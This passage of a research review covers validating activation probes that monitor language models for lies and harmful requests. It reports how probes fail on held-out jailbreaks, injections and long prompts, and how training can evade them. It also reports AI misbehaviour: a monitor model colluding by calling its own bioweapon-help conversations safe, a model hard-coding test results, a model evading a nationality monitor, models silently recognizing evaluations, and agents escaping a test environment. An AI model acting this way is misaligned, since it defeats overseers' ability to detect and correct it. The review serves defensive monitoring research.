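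When training changes the monitored property, a different probe reading may be correct. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained two models on synthetic documents meant to change the models' beliefs. They then applied truth probes fitted before this training to statements about real and fictional things. On Qwen3-14B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

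The model's own answers about what exists had become less reliable. It now gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be accurate readings of a changed belief, much as a high BIS under ketamine may reflect a dream. The results for Llama 3.3 70B fit this explanation less well. After the training, its answers also separated real things from invented ones much less clearly, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

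The old probe's AUROC also depended on how Nutter's team added the new material. When they trained the base version of Qwen on the same documents and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.65.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse harmful requests: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. Each method moved the internal direction associated with refusal away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. For all three base models, the version trained on reasoning differed most from the rest.

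The parts of the network responsible for refusal changed as well. When Nguyen's team swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama, the largest effect after training on plain imitation came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training on reasoning, the largest effect came from one of the blocks that process each token separately. Two models can therefore refuse the same request through different mechanisms, which matters for a monitor that reads their internal states.

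Nguyen and colleagues did not test a frozen probe, so their results do not show that one would fail, and a rotated direction is only weak evidence of failure. A probe for harmful requests may also depend on how a model recognizes harm rather than on how it refuses. The comparison with preference training is less controlled than the other comparison because preference training required a different set of examples.

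Before an update, Duan tried to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose, using features of the probe and the original model. The predictions beat simple averages from past tests in three of four settings, including one with a kind of update absent from the training data. Such predictions could help a developer decide which probes to check first, but they would miss most threshold failures. A rule based on Duan's limits for AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

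### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

In the cases so far, each new model was derived from the old one, so a given entry in the list of activations has kept roughly the same role. Models trained separately from scratch have no such correspondence. Their lists may not even be the same length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, while Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096.

The direct evidence is sparse but consistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a direction from one sleeper agent worked on others with the same base model but not on those with a different one, so they had to repeat their method for each base model. Tools for reading activations do not always transfer even between models in the same family. Tsatsos cites a 2024 comparison in which a dictionary of features from the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as a dictionary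 made for the chat version, but the same approach did poorly on a small Gemma model.

A developer could try to translate activations between unrelated models with the same kind of map that realignment uses. Dingeto expects this to work, reasoning that such a map relates the activations of different models. But the drift experiments compared models only with later versions of themselves, and Lee and Kondor's proof covers models with identical outputs, which unrelated models don't have. In the BeaverTails experiment described earlier, probes moved to a different language model without recalibration lost about a third of their recall.

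## Do probes for harmful requests hold up on kinds of attack they have not seen?

Probes for harmful requests often don't hold up well enough on unfamiliar kinds of attack to be used alone. A probe usually still ranks these attacks above harmless requests, but at a strict threshold it can miss most of them, including entire families. This is partly because probes respond to how a request is worded as well as to what the user wants. Google and Anthropic have had better results by changing how their probes combine scores across a text and by passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier.

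### What the wording gives away

An intent probe uses a model's activations to estimate how likely a request is to seek harmful help. Those activations also carry information about vocabulary, phrasing and topic. Researchers usually train the probe on a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones, written by different people for different purposes. If the harmful set contains blunt questions about weapons and the ordinary set contains questions about cooking and homework, the probe can separate them perfectly without detecting intent.

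Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections as the training data. The team then trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection and tested it on others. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two standard sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

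A badly placed threshold can't explain all of these failures. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe flagged 10% of the harmless requests in a new collection but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Any threshold low enough to catch even one HarmBench request would therefore also flag at least 10% of those harmless requests.

Wang's team also trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have relied on vocabulary too, though this result doesn't show that they did. The 2025 version of the paper compares the probes with these classifiers only on familiar datasets, so it also doesn't show whether both fail on the same new requests.

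Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, such as baking bread, but kept the grammar and length. Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites from two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned how the requests were phrased. Alarming words also affected them, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process.

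The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang's team asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, they classified at least 96% correctly in each of four collections. But training did little to make the probes use that information, because style alone was enough to separate the two classes in the training data.

### Training on alarming but harmless requests

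On XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions share alarming words, the probes that Tsatsos trained on the four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, so the probes used more than the spelling of the words.

Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for text alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

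At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Some of these false alarms may be labeling errors, since OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation.

As described earlier, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe questions in XSTest missed most of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos had trained these probes on all of XSTest, so the threshold was probably set using their training questions. Probes tend to give more extreme scores to questions they were trained on, which may explain part of the drop in detection.

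Alarming words affect these probes much as muscle activity affects BIS, since both usually accompany the hidden state but can appear or disappear independently of it. But unlike muscle activity, which is not part of consciousness, the words of a request are most of the evidence about what the user wants, so a developer can't simply filter them out. Someone operating a probe also doesn't know which requests an attacker has disguised, whereas an anesthetist knows when a patient has received a muscle relaxant.

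### Holding out datasets and kinds of attack

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 105,000 prompts from 18 sources to measure how much ordinary tests overstate a probe's performance. The prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as emails). Fomin trained a probe on all the sources but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each source.

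On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when they came from different sources. Across four models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Under the Gaussian model, the drop for Llama means losing about half of the separation between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts.

Fomin then held out every source in a category at once:

| Category | Accuracy, one source held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
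|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Holding out a whole category instead of a single source made the probes much worse only on direct harmful requests. The two sources in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar activations, so training on one helps with the other. On jailbreaks and injections, the probes did about equally well whether one source or the whole category was held out. However, several mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks or injections, so the probes had probably trained on some even when those categories were held out.

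A classifier could identify a prompt's source from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Many sources contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognizing their source. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small sources more weight and removing the directions that best identified the source. None changed average accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one injection dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that the directions also carry information about harm.

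Models can often recognize harmful requests when asked, so asking them before the probe takes its reading might help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each request telling the model to classify it as malicious or benign. They again tested on sources absent from training, and AUROC rose by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and only 0.006 on Qwen, where it was already high. Telling the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well. The improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from preparing the model to classify rather than from asking it about harm.

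### Whole families at a strict threshold

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested linear probes on twelve families of published jailbreaks, none of which were in the training data. The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across four models, but at a target false-positive rate of 1%, they caught an average of only 19% to 42% of the attacks.

The probes did worse on some attacks than the averages suggest. At that threshold, they caught nothing on any of the four models from one family of suffix attacks, which add text to the end of a request. On Mistral 7B, the AUROC for this family was 0.968. The Gaussian model would predict a recall of about 62% from that AUROC, so the scores evidently did not follow a bell curve. Attacks built from the same template can get very similar scores, so a threshold slightly above those scores misses all of them.

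A simple check for improbable text caught every attack in this family on three of the models. It missed most attacks written in fluent language, but it shows that a text-based check can catch attacks that a probe misses.

The thresholds also depended on which harmless prompts the team used to set them. When the team set them to flag 5% of a set of curated harmless instructions, the probes flagged 12% to 20% of real users' harmless prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts fixed the false alarms but lowered recall, from 95% to 71% on Llama 2, so some of the earlier high detection rates had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts.

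Adding examples of a missed attack can help a detector catch it, but may weaken detection of other attacks. Tehabsim's team showed this with MTK, a detector that compares a request's activations with those of stored examples. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with ones resembling the suffix attacks. On Llama 3, recall for the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall for the other families fell from 47% to 10%, and the suffix attacks also became harder to detect. Linear probes use their training data differently, so they may not show the same trade-off.

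Some held-out families are easier to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that AdvGuard, a graph-based detector, caught 99.98% of attacks from four families held out in turn, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract a model's hidden instructions, so they may have more in common than Tehabsim's twelve.

### Long prompts and long conversations

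In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained them on short prompts and conversations with several turns. They tested the probes on new examples of both and on three kinds of input absent from training: very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

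The table shows the percentage of attacks missed. The last column gives false alarms on long harmless prompts.

| Detector | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
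| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, its tokens get only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the signal.

Kramár's team trained the linear probe the same way but used the highest average over a short run of tokens as the final score. This reduced misses on long prompts from 99% to 2%, so the probe's direction had not been the main problem. But false alarms on long harmless prompts rose to 14%, because longer text has more chances to produce a misleadingly high score. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a 900,000-token prompt would contain at least one about 59% of the time.

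The selected probe reduces this problem by calculating attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest. On long attacks, it performed about as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, although that probe cost 22 times as much to train. The team chose this design after comparing test results, so the reported figures may slightly overstate its performance.

The new design did little to help the probe catch attacks rewritten as stories, and the probe still missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both but is far more expensive to run. Kramár's team therefore let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to the larger model. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model produced a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainty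 ranges were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can keep changing a request until it gets through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had modified. Kramár's team acknowledges that its own methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

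The most extensive published test against attackers who adapt is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system judged requests and replies separately, and attackers got past it by splitting up harmful requests or disguising the replies. The new classifier judges each reply in the context of the whole conversation, because a disguised request often becomes recognizable once the model starts to answer it.

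They also trained a linear probe to read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 as the model writes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. They then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who try to break a system to test it) whose work had never been used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

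This is much better than Tehabsim's results, but the tests differ. The Anthropic probe could read the reply as well as the request, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply was harmful. New red-teamers may also use familiar kinds of attack. The team cut all conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the test does not cover prompts as long as those on which Google's linear probe failed. The team also reports no separate result for conversations with several turns.

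In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The probe shares fewer errors with the larger classifier than another text classifier does, which makes the combined score more accurate. In a month-long trial on real traffic, run without affecting users, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

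Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, and no single method drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The discovery rate was about 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous system. But with only one discovery, a standard 95% interval extends to about 0.028, which is above the previous system's rate, so the test does not firmly establish that the new system is harder to break.

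## Which validation practices guard against these failures?

The best-supported practice is to test a probe on whole kinds of lying or attack that its developers kept out of training. Resetting the probe's threshold after every model update also works well and takes little effort. Other practices, such as comparing the probe with a text-only detector, catch particular errors that can go unnoticed when the AUROC is good. No practice can show that a probe will work on a mechanism nobody thought to test. Anesthesiology's remedies apply only partly, mainly because an auditor often doesn't know how a lie came about.

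### Where the comparison with anesthesia breaks down

Anesthetists can allow for a misleading bispectral index (BIS) because they know which drug they gave. An auditor who reads a model's denial usually can't tell whether it comes from a hidden instruction, a trained reflex or a deliberate plan, so advice such as "expect a high BIS after ketamine" has no direct counterpart for AI models. Natarajan's matched probes have the same weakness, since a developer has to know which type of lie to expect before choosing a probe. But developers do know which version of a model is running, so remedies that depend only on the version transfer well to AI monitors.

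Gas alarms measure the anesthetic that has gone into the patient rather than the brain signal, and in BAG-RECALL they did at least as well as BIS. The nearest counterpart for a model is a record of its training, though training data is much harder to interpret than a gas concentration. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

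The developers of BIS fitted it to 215 people, and hospitals then used it on other patients. This works for most adults because their brains respond similarly to propofol. Language models vary more. When Goyal and colleagues gave a lie detector only the text of a conversation, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 on a Mistral model to 0.91 on a Gemma model. They warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

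A model also differs from a patient's brain in that training might teach it to fool the monitor. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that this risk is smaller than it looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning grades a model's outputs, so it puts less pressure on the activations. The model also relies on its existing internal representations, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. The team reports surprisingly little pressure against probes in its own reinforcement-learning experiments.

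That argument applies only to training that doesn't use the probe. When Fel's team let training lower a probe's score by adjusting the activations directly, the original probe lost most of its accuracy, though refitted probes still worked. A developer who trains against a probe therefore needs labelled examples held out from that training, both to check the old probe and to fit a new one.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The lies used to test a probe may therefore differ internally from the lies a model tells in real use.

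In other ways, AI researchers have a much easier task. They can record every activation at every layer, while scalp electrodes pick up only a faint sum over many neurons. They can also replay one conversation through ten versions of a model, or change a single sentence and run it again, whereas anesthesiologists could not give the same patient ketamine and propofol a thousand times. This access makes testing easier, although a probe may still decode the activations incorrectly. AI developers can do far more testing in advance than anesthesiologists could, which partly makes up for knowing less when an alarm sounds.

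### Stating the conditions of validation

A probe could come with a statement like a medical device's indications for use, which specify the patients and purposes the device is meant for. The probe's statement would give the model version, the layer, the prompt format, how each kind of lie in the tests came about, and which harmless answers the developer used to set the threshold. It would also list known failures, such as the instruction-pair probe's reversed ranking on denied knowledge. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for "audit cards", which would record the level and type of access behind an evaluation.

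Such a statement is meant to stop people from relying on a probe where nobody has tested it. There is no experimental evidence that it works, and it did not work in anesthesia, where the 1997 investigators named the drugs they had tested but anesthetists went on to use the index with ketamine. It is likely to help even less with probes that detect lies, because the person using the probe may not know which of the listed conditions applies.

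### Holding out whole mechanisms

Developers usually test a probe on a random share of their examples, held out from training. The training data then still contains examples similar to every test case, so a probe can do well by using features that only those examples share. Holding out every example of one mechanism and testing on those removes the similar examples from training. This guards against probes that fail because the direction representing lying changes with the mechanism, and against probes that rely on a proxy that accompanies lying in only some settings.

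Goyal and colleagues provide the clearest recent measurement. They trained probes on instructed lies from Liars' Bench, in which a prompt tells the model to deceive the user about whether a simple statement is true. They tested the probes, without refitting, on three other kinds of lie from the same collection. Two of these, denied knowledge and deliberately changed answers to hazardous questions, were described earlier. In the third, called the convincing game, the model contradicts its established description of itself. The study used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but not every model had data for every kind of lie.

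With the most data and full access to the activations, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies but only 0.67 on the other kinds of lies. Under the Gaussian model, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 83% to 4%. A developer who tested only on randomly held-out examples of instructed lies would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 and missed this drop.

Some of the drop may come from doubtful labels that Cooney's team found in the dataset of changed answers. If every answer their checker disputed had the wrong label, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 0.77 on the Llama part of the dataset. But the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, so label errors can't explain the whole drop.

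The score falls further when the new lies differ more from the training lies. On Llama, AUROC dropped by 0.18 for the convincing game and by 0.49 for changed answers. The convincing game's prompts can also instruct the model to lie, as the training prompts did. A developer who held out only that dataset would have tested a new topic more than a new mechanism, and would have been too confident in the monitor.

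The held-out lies should also not be used to choose the probe's settings. In Goyal's experiments, probes kept getting better at detecting instructed lies as the number of training conversations rose from 100 to 3,000. But on new kinds of lie, probes that read hidden layers held steady up to about 560 conversations and then got worse. Choosing the amount of data by the score on familiar lies would therefore have produced a probe that transfers less well. A developer needs one group of mechanisms for training, another for choosing settings and a third for the final test. The developers of BIS split their recordings into thirds for similar reasons, but by case rather than by drug.

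### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a probe fails on a fraction f of all the mechanisms it might meet, and that the tests use a random sample of k of them. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − f)ᵏ. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Held-out mechanisms, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
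|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failure weakens the result considerably. If a probe passes nine tests out of ten, the bound is 39% instead of 26%.

Cooney and colleagues' strong hope would require, for example, claiming with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some particular goal. A safety argument would need a failure rate for new mechanisms on the order of 5%, although that isn't the same as 95% confidence about one belief. Showing a rate that low would take 59 held-out mechanisms without a single failure. By comparison, Liars' Bench has seven datasets, and the FIBS training data has 28 families.

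The number used in the formula should be the number of distinct mechanisms tested, which can be smaller than the number of datasets. Natarajan's team wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, but the resulting probes fell into four groups. Passing 16 independent tests would give a bound of 17%, but if the 16 types are really four mechanisms, the bound is 53%. For BIS, the number of held-out mechanisms was zero, because the three drugs behind its good results in volunteers were all GABAergic, like those in the development database.

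Even with a correct count, we still have to assume that the next mechanism comes from the same pool as the ones tested. This is doubtful for trained-in lies, because tests require cases where the model's beliefs can be verified, and these may be mostly easy ones. The assumption is false for probes that screen users' requests. An attacker keeps trying methods until one works, so even a small share of failures may be enough to let an attack through. Testing for this requires attacks by people or programs that adapt to the probe.

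### A small validation plan

Suppose a developer wants to use a lie probe as an alarm and decides that it must catch at least half of the lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. A modest plan could look like this:

1. The developer writes down what counts as a lie and what counts as a pass before running any tests.
2. The developer sets aside ten mechanisms, grouped by how the lie comes about: instructions, pressure, a persona, a trained-in secret and so on. Each has 200 checked lies and 200 honest answers to similar questions.
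3. The developer sets the threshold on 10,000 ordinary honest answers. With so many, the true false-positive rate should be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000, it could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.
4. The probe passes on a mechanism if it catches at least 113 of the 200 lies. A probe with a true recall of 50% would do that less than 5% of the time.
5. The developer runs a text-only classifier and the model's self-report on the same answers.
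6. After each model update, the developer resets the threshold and repeats the tests.

If the probe passes all ten, the developer can report an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate for new mechanisms from the same pool. The 200 similar honest answers are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate, but they are enough to detect a probe that flags every denial.

Current probes would probably miss the pass mark. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* caught at least half of the lies for only two of its eight hidden secrets, even at a looser false-positive rate of 2%. A developer could lower the mark, but the reason should be that a weaker monitor is still useful, not that the probe missed the original mark.

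### Known cases for each new version

Model updates can shift a probe's scores, rotate the direction it should read, or both. Shire and Kim's results strongly support resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts, and the evidence for refitting the probe is also good. The known cases should stay the same across versions, because otherwise a change in the results might come from the cases instead of the model.

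Stored lies, unlike stored harmless prompts, may become mislabeled when a model is retrained. Retraining can change what the model believes, as it did in Nutter's experiment, so a statement that was a lie for the old model may not be one for the new model. The developer therefore has to check the new model's beliefs before reusing the labels. A fixed test set also covers only known mechanisms, so it can show that an update broke the probe, but not that the probe handles new behavior the update introduced.

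### Baselines, recall and labels

A text-only classifier shows how much a probe could achieve without reading the model's internal state. Goyal's team reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma from text alone, so a probe that scored 0.91 there would have added nothing. For hidden goals, self-report is just as important a comparison, since it matched the FIBS probe's median. There is strong evidence that such baselines expose inflated results, but beating them proves less, because the activations also contain proxies that simple text classifiers miss, such as whether the model is obeying its prompt.

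Simple measurements may transfer better than rich ones. On the changed answers, Goyal and colleagues got their best results from the text plus eight numbers summarizing the probabilities the model assigned to its own reply. Adding data from the model's hidden layers made detection modestly worse. They suggest that the eight numbers depend little on the kind of lie, so a probe has less to overfit.

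Reporting recall at a threshold fixed in advance guards against mistaking a probe with a high AUROC for a useful alarm. Al Zami's layer 40 probe had a high AUROC but was useless as an alarm. The harmless cases used to set the threshold have to resemble those in actual use, and Tehabsim's curated instructions did not.

Label checks protect against a different error, in which the probe is right and the label is wrong. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor or just picked up a habit of phrasing, so Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should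 respond. A team that doesn't decide this before seeing the results can count either outcome as a success.

There is good evidence that label errors matter, but the available checks are imperfect, as the discussion of hidden beliefs showed. The best researchers can currently do is see whether several checks agree. Some would prefer to collect examples of deception from models in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues consider this worthwhile but not sufficient alone, because a researcher still has to establish what the model believed and wanted.

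### Training on varied lies

Training a probe on more mechanisms can improve it, but leaves fewer mechanisms for testing. A developer can get around this by training on all but one mechanism, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each mechanism, as Al Zami's team did. The results then apply to probes trained on slightly less data than the final one.

More varied training examples improved detection of unfamiliar lies in Al Zami's study but not in Cooney's. Adding more examples of a single kind is not a substitute. In Goyal's experiments, adding more instructed lies reduced AUROC on other kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, with exceptions on Gemma and Qwen. Cooney and colleagues propose training detectors on a diverse set of model organisms, which would at least include lies the models were not instructed to tell.

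### An independent channel

A second monitor can catch what the probe misses if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each catch 40% of lies and flag 2% of honest answers, and an alarm from either triggers a review. If their errors are unrelated, together they catch 64% of lies and flag about 4% of honest answers. If they miss exactly the same lies, they still catch only 40%.

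Monitors that seem independent can still fail together, as the three anesthesia monitors did with ketamine. A probe and another tool that reads the same activations may also share errors. Fraser-Taliente's tool, which translates activations into sentences, is useful for checking a probe's findings, but it is less independent of the probe than a monitor that reads the model's outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

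Text monitors have weaknesses that probes lack. FAR.AI's Deception Team trained a monitor model that judged nearly every conversation accurately but always declared its own conversations safe when it had helped with bioweapons in them. Nothing in the input told it who had written the conversation. The team trained another model to fix a programming problem by hard-coding the expected test result and then to justify this with a dubious argument. A weaker model accepted the solution, even after a warning to watch for that trick. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't collude with the model or be persuaded by an argument.

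The evidence for combining the two is fairly good for harmful requests, where Google and Anthropic both found that a probe and a larger classifier did better together. There is less evidence that the combination helps with lies, because the test of Cooney's judge favored lies that the models' reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues also note that this approach depends on a trustworthy judge.

Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as a check. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitors that read activations, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.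 Developers may rely more on probes as it gets harder to check them against what a model writes.

### What auditors need

An outside auditor needs access from the developer before applying any of these practices. Goyal and colleagues measured how lie detection performance varies with access to the model's internals, the number of labelled conversations, and the size of the probe.

For familiar lies, activations from a single layer near the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 conversations reached 0.92, slightly more than a detector with 3,000 conversations and no activations (0.90). With one layer and 3,000 conversations, AUROC was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added little. A company that won't release a whole model could therefore give auditors much of what they need to detect familiar lies by sharing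 one layer's activations.

On unfamiliar lies, however, neither more conversations of the same kind nor more layers reliably helped. A 25-fold larger probe raised AUROC slightly, by 0.03 on average. The experiment did not vary the number of kinds of lie used in training, which Al Zami's results suggest matters more. An auditor negotiating with a developer should therefore probably ask for several verified kinds of lie before asking for thousands more examples of one.

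The auditor also has to trust that the shared activations are genuine. Goyal's team used 1,500 very small classifiers to study a related problem, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at detecting this (AUROC about 0.50). Seeing activations from either the layer nearest the output or the layer nearest the input improved detection. The layer nearest the input presumably still carries information about what the model really received. An auditor might want an early layer to check that the data are authentic and a late one to detect lies, but nobody has tested this on a large language model.

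Actual audits can involve much less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An auditor who can't run the model or obtain its activations can't reproduce a developer's probe results or test the probe on new mechanisms.

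### What developers disclosed in 2026

The most detailed disclosures are about probes that detect harmful requests. Google and Anthropic both published miss rates, false-alarm rates and results on attacks that were not in the training data. Companies have published much less about how well their internal monitors would detect a model that deceives its developers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case for safety into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many settings is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain contexts. An appendix describes the monitoring of internal use, including evaluations of the automated monitors and their limitations. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic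 raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Two of the limitations Anthropic lists are close to the problems described here. Models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Bird Labs, the model organism that had a hidden goal only for enterprise customers, is a small example of such misalignment.

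Other disclosures concern whether monitors were running at all. The same blog post mentions that a classifier, discussed in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A validated probe would not protect against either problem. Regularly sending known cases through the live system, instead of testing only the probe, would be one way to find such gaps sooner.

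Mowshowitz also highlights the report's disclosure that training put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable to the grader, which would make the reasoning a less independent check on a probe and a less reliable source of probe labels.

METR published an outside assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic's rating of "low" was probably right, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples missing from the public version led them to think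 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

Testing on held-out mechanisms is meant to address the same doubt about whether the methods would notice a higher risk. A monitor that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it has raised alarms in comparable cases where something was wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues could not check this because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but METR states that the review has no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.
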